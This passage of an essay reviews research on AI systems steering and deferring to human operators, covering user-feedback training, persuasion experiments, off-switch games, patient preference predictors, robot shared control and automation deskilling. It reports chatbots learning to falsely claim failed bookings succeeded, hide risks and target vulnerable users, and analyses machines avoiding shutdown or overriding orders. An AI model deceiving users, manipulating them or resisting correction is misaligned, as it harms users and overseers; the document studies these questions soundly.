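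Another remedy is to score everything by the person's original preferences. The engineer's agent would then send two full explanations, for a score of 12. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps serving those preferences, it may encourage the patterns even when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

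### Training on a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when chatbots learn from their users' approval. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The main chatbot was the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which had already been through safety training. After each round, the researchers trained it towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones.

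In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. This has the same structure as the engineer's two proposals, because influencing the user at one step earned a better rating at the next. Williams and colleagues admit, however, that the set-up is unrealistic.

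The harmful behaviour persisted even when most users rated the chatbot sensibly. In a setting that resembled therapy, as few as 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging things like drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

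Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training material. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. That is probably harder to catch, because a user who stays at home never discovers that the booking failed.

No real people took part, so these results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does in commercial products. The finding about the 2% depends less than the others on whether the simulated users are realistic on average. It requires only that a few users reward harmful replies and that the model can identify those users from the conversation.

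### How much does knowing the person add?

Personal information is useful for steering only to the extent that different people respond best to different things. If *q*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that person *i* makes the target choice after seeing *x*, the gain from choosing a separate *x* for each person is

average of [max *q*ᵢ(*x*)] − max of [average *q*ᵢ(*x*)]

Tailoring a proposal's format to each person raises approval only if people prefer different formats. Suppose half of all operators approve a brief proposal with probability 0.7 and a detailed one with probability 0.3, and the other half do the reverse. Showing everyone the same format gives an approval rate of 0.5, while showing each operator the format they prefer gives 0.7. If everyone prefers brief proposals, tailoring adds nothing. The therapy chatbot's users resembled the mixed group, because a reply that pleased the vulnerable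 users would have displeased the rest. In Dezfouli and colleagues' shapes task, a single order for everyone was enough to produce extra errors.

Results from experiments on political persuasion seem to conflict about which of these situations is typical. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint, reports a trial in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

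In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect in experiments with almost 77,000 participants. They gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, trained models on data that also included nine facts such as age and party, and used these facts to select replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points of persuasion on average, and no method added more than one point. A typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

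The two results use different units, and both of the smaller trial's figures compare GPT-4 with human opponents. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests that personal information multiplied the odds of an opponent reaching a given level of agreement with GPT-4 by about 1.5. If half of the opponents would otherwise have reached that level, this would raise the share to 60%. That is a large effect, but it comes from about 150 debates per condition, and the 81.7% increase in odds has a confidence interval of 26.3% to 161.4%. The larger experiments tested several methods on hundreds of issues, so they are the better guide to what personal facts add to a single political conversation.

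A more recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why the effect might be small. It compared AI systems with elite debaters, professional fundraisers and others. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and the number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive each group was. People who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than people who relied on facts.

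A chatbot also learns about a person during the conversation, so a profile may have little to add. This would fit Psych-201, where age and nationality barely improved forecasts once a model had seen someone's earlier choices. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Part of that gain may come from the chatbot adapting to the person's replies, though a conversation also has room for more claims.

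The participants in these experiments were strangers who talked to an AI for about ten minutes about an issue the researchers had chosen. None of the experiments tested a system that had worked with someone for a year. The engineer's agent has records of thousands of her decisions, and it can try a new presentation every day and record what happens. LongNAP's forecasts of phone use improved considerably with training on one person's records, so a long record may also help with steering, though this is still an untested guess.

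Repetition also matters because persuasion can fade. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were contacted again five to ten months later. A campaign that wants votes next year may therefore gain little from one conversation, but an agent that wants an engineer's approval needs its influence to last only until the engineer approves.

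### When does influence violate autonomy?

Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument is still choosing for her own reasons. In a 2019 article on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation differs from this kind of persuasion because it is hidden. They say a manipulator exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, so that she acts for reasons she can't see and therefore can't assess.

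The game with the two squares fits this description well, since it exploited how people learn from rewards and would probably have failed if players had known the trick. Li and Yin's altered explanations also fit, even the ones that made people more accurate, because participants believed they were reading the AI's reasons when they were reading explanations chosen to influence their decisions. If Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are right, this kind of influence is objectionable even when the outcome is good.

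Political persuasion is harder to classify. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could read every argument, but they were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Whether they felt that the persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People may have taken a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, which a persuader could exploit. Or a longer list may have been more likely to include the argument that mattered to them, in which case they were responding to a reason. The researchers say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

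Cass Sunstein, a defender of nudges, argues that some influence of this sort is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and whatever comes first will sell better. He accepts that some nudges are manipulative, but he doesn't object to designing the setting of a choice in itself, particularly if the design is open and people can still choose differently. His point about unavoidable influence also applies to the engineer's queue, which has to be in some order.

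This defence is right that the agent must show her some *x*, but the agent doesn't have to search for the one most likely to get her approval. The company could instead sort the queue by how much damage a mistake would do, without using any prediction of her answer. Her approvals would still depend partly on the order, but nobody would have chosen that order to get them.

The mathematics of steering can't determine which influences are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the numbers in Bob's case can also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, the system might introduce him to exercise, which he hates at first and later values. Many people would see that change as help, even though the scores could be identical.

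In a 2017 article, Karen Yeung calls nudges that are personal and keep changing "hypernudges", and argues that asking for people's consent is not an adequate safeguard against them. A critic can inspect a cafeteria's layout because it is the same for every customer. An agent that revises its wording after each of the engineer's decisions has no fixed wording to inspect, and the engineer could hardly give informed consent to thousands of adjustments that nobody has made yet. The company could still tell her what goal the adjustments serve. She might agree to wording chosen to help her catch mistakes, but refuse wording chosen to get her approval.

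## If a machine can forecast the operator's answer, why should it still ask?

Instead of steering the engineer, an agent that can forecast her approval could carry out the step without asking. If the forecast is right, the servers end up in the same state as if it had asked, and she has one fewer message to read. Assistants that offer help unprompted, such as the one built on general user models, are already a step towards this. What she loses depends partly on how often the forecasts are wrong and partly on whether her decision matters apart from its result.

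### The off-switch game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, *r*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ₕ and *a*ᵣ are the person's and the machine's actions, and *θ* is what the person wants. Only the person knows *θ*, so the machine has to infer it from what she does. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that this gives her a reason to behave informatively, because a machine that understands her goal is more useful to her. For example, the engineer might explain a rejection carefully so that she doesn't have to review many similar proposals.

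*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same researchers, uses a very small assistance game to study when a machine would let someone switch it off. The machine can take an action worth *U* to the person. She knows *U*, but the machine has only probabilities for it. If the machine acts at once, she gets *U*. If it switches itself off, she gets 0. If it waits for her decision, she lets it act when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so she gets the larger of *U* and 0.

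Deference here means waiting for her decision. Its value is what she can expect from it, minus what she can expect from the better of the machine's other two options:

value of deference = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E[ ] stands for the average over the machine's probabilities. The result can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as either alternative. The result is above zero whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by learning something for free.

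Suppose the engineer's agent wants to reorganise the backups, which would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she would stop the bad reorganisations. So asking gains 4. The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more certain:

| Probability that the step is good | Act alone | Ask | Gain from asking |
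|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

In the original game, asking has no downside, so the agent would still ask when its forecast is 0.99. But questions take up the engineer's time. If each one lowers her payoff by 0.2, asking at 0.99 leaves her 0.1 worse off than if the agent had acted alone, so an agent that cares only about her interests won't ask. In this model, a better forecast removes the reason to ask, even if the agent has no selfish goal or wish to escape supervision.

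The result also depends on how much harm a bad step would do. As long as acting alone is better than doing nothing, the gain from asking is (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the step is good and *L* is the loss if it is bad. If a step might destroy the only copy of some customer records, *L* might be 500. Even when *p* is 0.99, asking would then gain 5, which is 25 times the burden of interrupting the operator. A machine that acts alone whenever approval is more than 95% likely would skip that question, but would still interrupt her about less certain steps that could do little harm.

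### An operator who makes mistakes

The off-switch game assumes that the person approves good actions and stops bad ones. If she does, forecasting her approval is the same as forecasting that a step is good for her. But the engineer approves almost everything at ten to six, so a 97% forecast of approval at that hour is very weak evidence that the step is good for her.

Suppose she judges a step correctly with probability *r*, whether it is good or bad, and the agent has to follow her answer. With stakes of +10 and −10, asking is worth

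10*pr* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = 10(*p* + *r* − 1)

Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and doing nothing 0. If the agent's forecast gives the action probability *p* of being good, acting alone is worth 10(2*p* − 1) on average. If the operator judges actions correctly with probability *r*, and the agent acts only when she approves, asking adds 10(*r* − *p*) when *p* is at least one half. The agent should therefore ask only if she is more reliable than its own forecast. If she is right 95% of the time and the agent is 99% sure, asking loses 0.4 on average, not counting her time.

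Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern of mistakes, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The person lets the action go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 5, she approves an action worth 10 to her 88% of the time, and an action worth 1 only 55% of the time. They show that the machine's incentive to wait depends on how much her chance of approving rises with *U*. Someone who almost always gives the same answer provides little reason to wait. In the mornings, the agent may already know what the engineer would tell it. At ten to six, her answer carries hardly any information, and the better response would be to ask her again tomorrow.

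Some people shouldn't have the final say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Applying the same reasoning to an adult engineer is less comfortable, because the agent itself would judge how competent she is.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a machine that can disobey orders. It treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then takes the action that best fits its estimate. They proved that if its model of her is correct, this machine does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The best machine obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. In their simulations, the machine became less obedient as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best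 ones available. A person who wants complete obedience therefore gives up any benefit of having the machine overrule her mistakes.

A person can also reason perfectly and still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a machine and a person who may each have information the other lacks. It shows that even when the person is perfectly rational, a machine assisting them sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. The agent might know from a sensor that a disk is about to fail, while the engineer sees only a sudden, expensive request to move data. In this model, more communication, such as the agent telling her about the disk, never worsens the best result the two can achieve together. But when they can exchange only a limited amount, more communication sometimes makes the machine defer less.

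### A confident forecast from a wrong model

All these arguments for acting alone assume that the machine's probabilities are sound. Milli and colleagues found that when the machine's model left out something the person cared about, the machine obeyed less than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a machine that always obeyed. Suppose the engineer refuses deletions in the week before an audit, but the agent's model includes only disk space and the risk of failure. The agent will tend to treat her refusals as mistakes and override them. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the machine more obedient, so the researchers recommend erring towards a more complicated model.

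They also propose a way to check the machine's model of the person. The machine obeys its first, say, ten orders, and for each one works out what it would have done if it had learned about the person from that order alone. A machine using their preferred method of estimation should nearly always have done what the person said. If it often would have done something else, its model probably lacks something, and it should go on obeying.

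*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that such a check would miss. Suppose the agent's software treats "archive" and "delete" as one action called "remove", and carries out every "remove" by deleting. When the engineer orders an archive, the agent records a "remove" order, which matches its forecast. Its forecasts could be right every time, yet it would delete files she wanted to keep once it started acting alone.

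Carey's main example is a programmer who gets a plus or minus sign wrong. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One machine in ten has the faulty formula 2 + 52*θ*, which makes the risky action look better in either case. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and *θ* is 1, so the person loses 50. These cases alone reduce her average by 2.5, more than the most she could gain.

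Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine treats the command only as evidence about *θ*, because the faulty machine calculates that it should carry on whatever *θ* is. If programmers instead force the machine to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. Even this fails if the machine can take a route on which she never gets to give the command. Carey therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

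The off switch is there for cases in which other precautions have failed. A machine that defers only when deferring is best according to its own model will probably fail to defer when that model is badly wrong. Designers can't fix this just by making the machine less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes a machine less useful, and that the loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from.

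A machine may also lose its reason to defer once it has learned all it can about the operator's goals. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The online article *updated deference* explains that if a machine defers because the operator knows more about her goals than it does, it may do even better to learn those goals by watching her. In the off-switch game, a completely certain machine gains nothing by asking a perfectly rational person and does worse by asking anyone less rational.

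If the machine stops asking because it has learned the operator's goals correctly, this may do her little harm. The danger is that it has learned them wrongly and no longer doubts them. The essay *Updated deference is not a strong argument* defends the use of uncertainty against this objection. In a comment on it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that uncertainty doesn't by itself keep a machine open to correction after it has taken in all the evidence. Its designers still need a learning method that reaches the right answer, which many researchers had hoped deference would make unnecessary.

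Watching someone may not be enough to learn what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if one action is best for two different goals, a machine can't be certain which goal a person has from seeing her take it, even if she is perfectly rational. The engineer may order nightly backups because she wants to protect the data or because she wants to pass the audit. An agent could forecast that order every night without learning which. If the audit requirement were dropped, the agent would have good reason to ask her whether she still wanted the backups, but only if its model still treated both goals as possible.

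The engineer's goal may also not exist yet. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has a true utility function, a single scale on which every outcome has a value. If some of her values can't be compared on one scale, there is no such function to estimate. She may be torn between a cheaper supplier and one that treats its staff better, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other. She may then settle what she prefers only by deciding, so asking her would help form her preference as well as reveal it.

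### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Even a correct forecast may be a poor substitute for a choice. Medical ethicists have long debated this for patients who can't decide for themselves. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the two usual standards for deciding on their behalf: substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and the best-interests standard, which means choosing what is best for the patient overall. Most people leave no written instructions, and those who do often haven't foreseen the situation they end up in.

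Relatives and court-appointed representatives therefore have to guess. According to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a research review, the guesses of estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed representatives are often no better than chance. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool called the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in imaginary cases. A model would then use the answers of people similar to a particular patient to estimate what she would want.

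One objection to predicting a patient's choice from traits such as age or religion is that these are usually not her reasons for wanting a treatment. If 80% of people like her would refuse a ventilator, that may be good evidence that she would too, but it doesn't show that anyone has considered her own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a language model trained on information about the individual patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the proposal, mentions people's social media as one possible source of this information.

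Personal data might well make the forecasts more accurate, as people's phone records did for LongNAP. But someone's messages about films and holidays may be little help in predicting whether she would want to live on a ventilator. She also wrote them when she was well, and people sometimes change their minds once they are ill.

The more basic disagreement is about what a correct forecast would achieve. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which surveyed German doctors, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. A doctor who thinks of autonomy as sovereignty wants the patient to weigh the options and make her own decision, which a predictor does nothing to help her do. An accurate predictor can help if the doctor instead thinks of autonomy as authenticity and wants the treatment to fit the patient's preferences.

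According to the survey's discussion, a decision by relatives doesn't give the patient sovereignty either. This considerably weakens the objection to predictors. Jardas and colleagues also argued in a 2022 article that autonomy-based criticisms of the predictor don't justify rejecting it. An unconscious patient can't make the choice, so the only question is whose guess to use. If the predictor guesses better than her brother, using it gives her more of what she would have wanted and takes no decision away from her.

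Earp and several of his co-authors answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They accept that some concerns have merit, but don't think these rule out developing the tool.

### When the operator can still answer

The argument for these predictors doesn't apply to the engineer, because she is awake and can answer. The patient's predictor replaces somebody else's guess, but the forecast would replace the engineer's own decision. Even a correct forecast would give her the outcome she would have chosen without letting her make the choice.

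*Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* discusses a resident with dementia whose carers ask what she wants for lunch. Giving her the meal she wants promotes her welfare, but the paper argues that asking also has value in itself, because exercising autonomy does. It cites evidence that being able to choose improves nursing-home residents' physical and psychological well-being. A carer who had served her for years could perhaps forecast her answer correctly every day, but if the carer stopped asking, the resident would lose the chance to choose for herself.

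One can add this to the off-switch calculation. Let *v* be the value to the person of making the choice herself, and *c* the cost of asking. For a rational operator and stakes of +10 and −10, the machine should ask when

10(1 − *p*) + *v* > *c*

As the forecast nears certainty, the first term approaches zero, and the machine should ask only if *v* is greater than *c*. For the resident's lunch, *v* may be fairly large and *c* is close to zero. For the engineer's two hundredth log file, *v* is probably zero, and may be negative if she hates being asked. For the choice of a new supplier, *v* is larger because she is responsible for the result and may notice a new problem while thinking it over.

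The original game leaves out *v* because it counts only the value of the machine's actions. Adding *v* doesn't make the machine safe, because the machine then has to estimate *v* too and could get it wrong. It might infer from the operator's quick approvals that she doesn't care about deciding, when in fact she is tired.

The engineer can avoid many questions by giving the agent a rule, such as to install routine updates by itself but ask before doing anything that deletes data. She has then decided about a whole class of steps, much as a patient does with written instructions, and she can withdraw the rule. If the agent only forecasts that she would agree to such a rule, it has no instruction from her, even if the forecast is correct. Setting the rule hardly reduces her autonomy at the time, though she may lose some skill if she rarely makes the decisions herself.

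### Robot arms that act on a forecast

Robotics researchers have tested how people react when a machine acts on its forecast of their goals. People who can't use their arms can control a robot arm with a joystick, but this is slow and tiring. In shared control, often called shared autonomy, the robot combines the user's commands with its own movements.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues describe a robot that has to infer which object its user wants. Its model assumes that she moves the joystick fairly efficiently towards her goal, so each movement makes some goals more probable and others less. The robot then moves towards all the possible goals at once, in proportion to their probabilities. The researchers had to make sure that only the user's movements counted as evidence. If the robot's own movements had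 counted too, each move towards a cup would have raised the estimated probability that she wanted the cup, even if the robot's first guess was wrong.

One study compared two ways for a robot to help a person controlling it with a joystick. One method helped from the start, while a more cautious one helped only once the robot was confident of the person's goal. Ten people with experience in robotics used both to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With the method that helped from the start, they were significantly faster and moved the joystick less, but felt significantly less in control. They also tended to prefer the cautious method, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. One participant admitted to being a little faster with the robot's help, but complained of "feeling it has a mind of its own".

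The two methods differed more in how much control people felt than in whether people said the robot had done what they wanted. So some people got the movement they wanted without feeling that they controlled it.

A second experiment used a harder task, spearing one of three bites of food with a fork on the robot's arm. The analysis covered 22 people without disabilities who tried four methods.

| Method | Who chooses the bite | Time taken | Felt control |
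|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | User | Slowest, level with the next | Highest |
| Help once the robot is confident | User | No significant difference from joystick only | Second |
| Help from the start | User | Faster than both | Third |
| Robot does everything | Robot | Fastest | Lowest |

Each increase in help reduced people's feeling of control, but it didn't always make them like the robot less. They ranked help from the start above help that waited until the robot was confident of their goal, the opposite of the tendency in the first experiment. The cautious robot was unsure of the goal 69% of the time. The hardest part of the task, turning the fork to face downwards, came at the beginning, so people had to do it themselves and got help only with the easier part.

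The fully automatic robot did not consider which bite the person wanted. One participant found it the fastest and easiest method, but complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". Users lost both control and the feeling of control, because they could no longer choose what the robot picked up. When the robot assisted from the start instead, users could still choose the bite but could not always adjust the fork. If the robot had the wrong location for the food, it kept pulling the fork back there despite the user's commands. A system that acts on a forecast also has to detect when the person is correcting it.

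In Collier, Narayan and Admoni's *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), the robot already knew the goal, so the study separates the effect of help from the effect of wrong forecasts. The arm's direction was a mixture of two commands:

output = *α* × robot's command + (1 − *α*) × user's command

As *α* rose from 0 to 1, the robot took shorter paths, but the 24 participants reported a weaker sense of agency. Even a perfect forecast of the goal might not prevent this loss, because people may care about how the arm moves as well as where it ends up.

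When participants could set *α* themselves with a dial, they rarely chose to go without help. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in 4.7%. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials they didn't move it during the task, so many of these settings may reflect the starting point more than a preference.

None of these participants needed the robot in daily life. Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks, either controlling it manually or letting it work automatically. Automatic control took much less effort, but people who used manual control were more satisfied on average at the end. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) reports that task times didn't differ significantly, and that mistakes reduced satisfaction sharply when the robot worked automatically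 but made little difference when the user was in control. The paper suggests that manual control gave people with few other opportunities a way to act for themselves. The sample was small, but these users seem to have found choosing and carrying out a movement worth the extra effort.

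## How do people lose control over systems they depend on?

Someone who moves a robot arm with a joystick can turn off the robot's help and still pick up the cup, though more slowly. The engineer may lose this fallback. If she tells her agent to handle all routine work by itself, and it runs the servers well for five years, she can still stop it, but she would then have to run servers she has hardly touched since she started using the agent. She would have lost much of her control even though no one manipulated her or ignored her orders.

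In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft that ran automatically while a human operator watched. Designers often automated these systems because they thought operators were unreliable, yet they left the same operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic controls failed.

### What happens to an operator who only watches

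Skill fades without practice. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may perform like a beginner when taking over, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the plant is probably doing something unusual.

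People also gradually forget how the process works, since they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills. The engineer ran the servers herself before she had the agent, but a successor hired to approve the agent's steps may never have run them.

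Attention drifts much faster than skill fades. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can replace the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an airliner that crashed at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wings correctly for take-off, and the warning system they relied on failed to alert them.

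An operator who isn't controlling a system also loses track of what it is doing. When control was manual, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who is only monitoring and suddenly has to take over has no time for that. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't know the engine was failing. When the autopilot failed too, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

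Whether an operator can take over depends on how much time there is. According to Bainbridge, a person can shut a process down manually if it can safely run for several minutes while she works out what is wrong. If it fails within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. In between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. But shutting down doesn't solve the problem for an aircraft in flight or for servers that customers are using. The engineer can stop the agent with her stop button, but she also has to be able to run the servers herself to control them.

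Bainbridge's remedies were to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to have them practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely get practice at work. Some operators seem to have wanted that practice. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

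### Experiments on taking over

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Kiris tested how losing track of a task affects people when automation fails. Participants kept varying amounts of control over a navigation task while using an expert system, a program that follows rules to recommend or make decisions. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working things out to passively receiving information. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight-deck research, reports that they also found an intermediate level of automation could offset the awareness people lost under full automation.

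Kaber and Endsley defined intermediate levels of automation in more detail by dividing a task into monitoring it, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. They assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In some trials, control switched to manual for a minute at random times. In others, the screen froze and the students answered questions about what was happening.

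Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to think of strategies, possibly because they then had too much to do. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which seems to report the same experiment, found that people recovered less well from a failure when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. The arrangement that helped most in normal operation therefore left people less prepared for a failure.

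*User Centered Design (VII)* cites a 2014 analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload but worsened their awareness and manual skills. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes laboratory work in which people who had been removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. Operators also can't rely on their feelings to warn them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, slower reactions to unannounced failures were associated with higher ratings of control.

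### Doctors before and after AI

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, but losing a professional skill might take months or years. Colonoscopy provides some longer-term evidence. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the camera's video and highlight suspected polyps.

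*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors got worse without AI after using it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused this fall, it led doctors to find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI.

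The study can't establish that the software caused the drop in adenoma detection. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so the change could reflect the season, some other trend, or differences between the patients. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived when the researchers adjusted for measured differences, but they could not adjust for differences that weren't recorded.

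*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study designed to look for a loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

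| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that range, though the two studies' intervals overlap and the studies counted different things. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish study suggests, but a smaller loss is possible.

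The two studies may also have measured different kinds of loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose much. They also performed about 174 colonoscopies each after they stopped using it, which would have given them time to readjust. Neither study shows what would happen to doctors who trained with AI from the beginning, and Bainbridge's argument suggests we should worry most about that group.

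### What does forecasting the operator add?

None of these systems needed a model of its operator. An autopilot responds to the aircraft and polyp-detection software responds to the video, and neither has to predict what the pilot or doctor will decide. The engineer could lose her skills in the same way by relying on a program that followed a fixed list of rules and had no information about her.

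An operator model makes it possible to automate more of the operator's work. The designers Bainbridge described could only automate tasks they could specify, and left the rest to people. An agent can learn from thousands of an engineer's past decisions to imitate how she decides whether an update can wait until Monday, without anyone having to specify how she does it. Automating such decisions may remove the tasks that used to keep her in practice. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply, and that AI brings new difficulties because it takes on cognitive tasks and its limits are hard for people to see.

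The model also affects which decisions she keeps. Suppose she used to make 100 decisions a week, and the agent now asks her only about the five it can't forecast confidently. She makes 260 decisions a year instead of 5,200, and those 260 are mostly the ones where her past decisions are least helpful. Making the easy decisions had helped her learn what the servers were doing and what a normal week looked like. Bainbridge argued more generally that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

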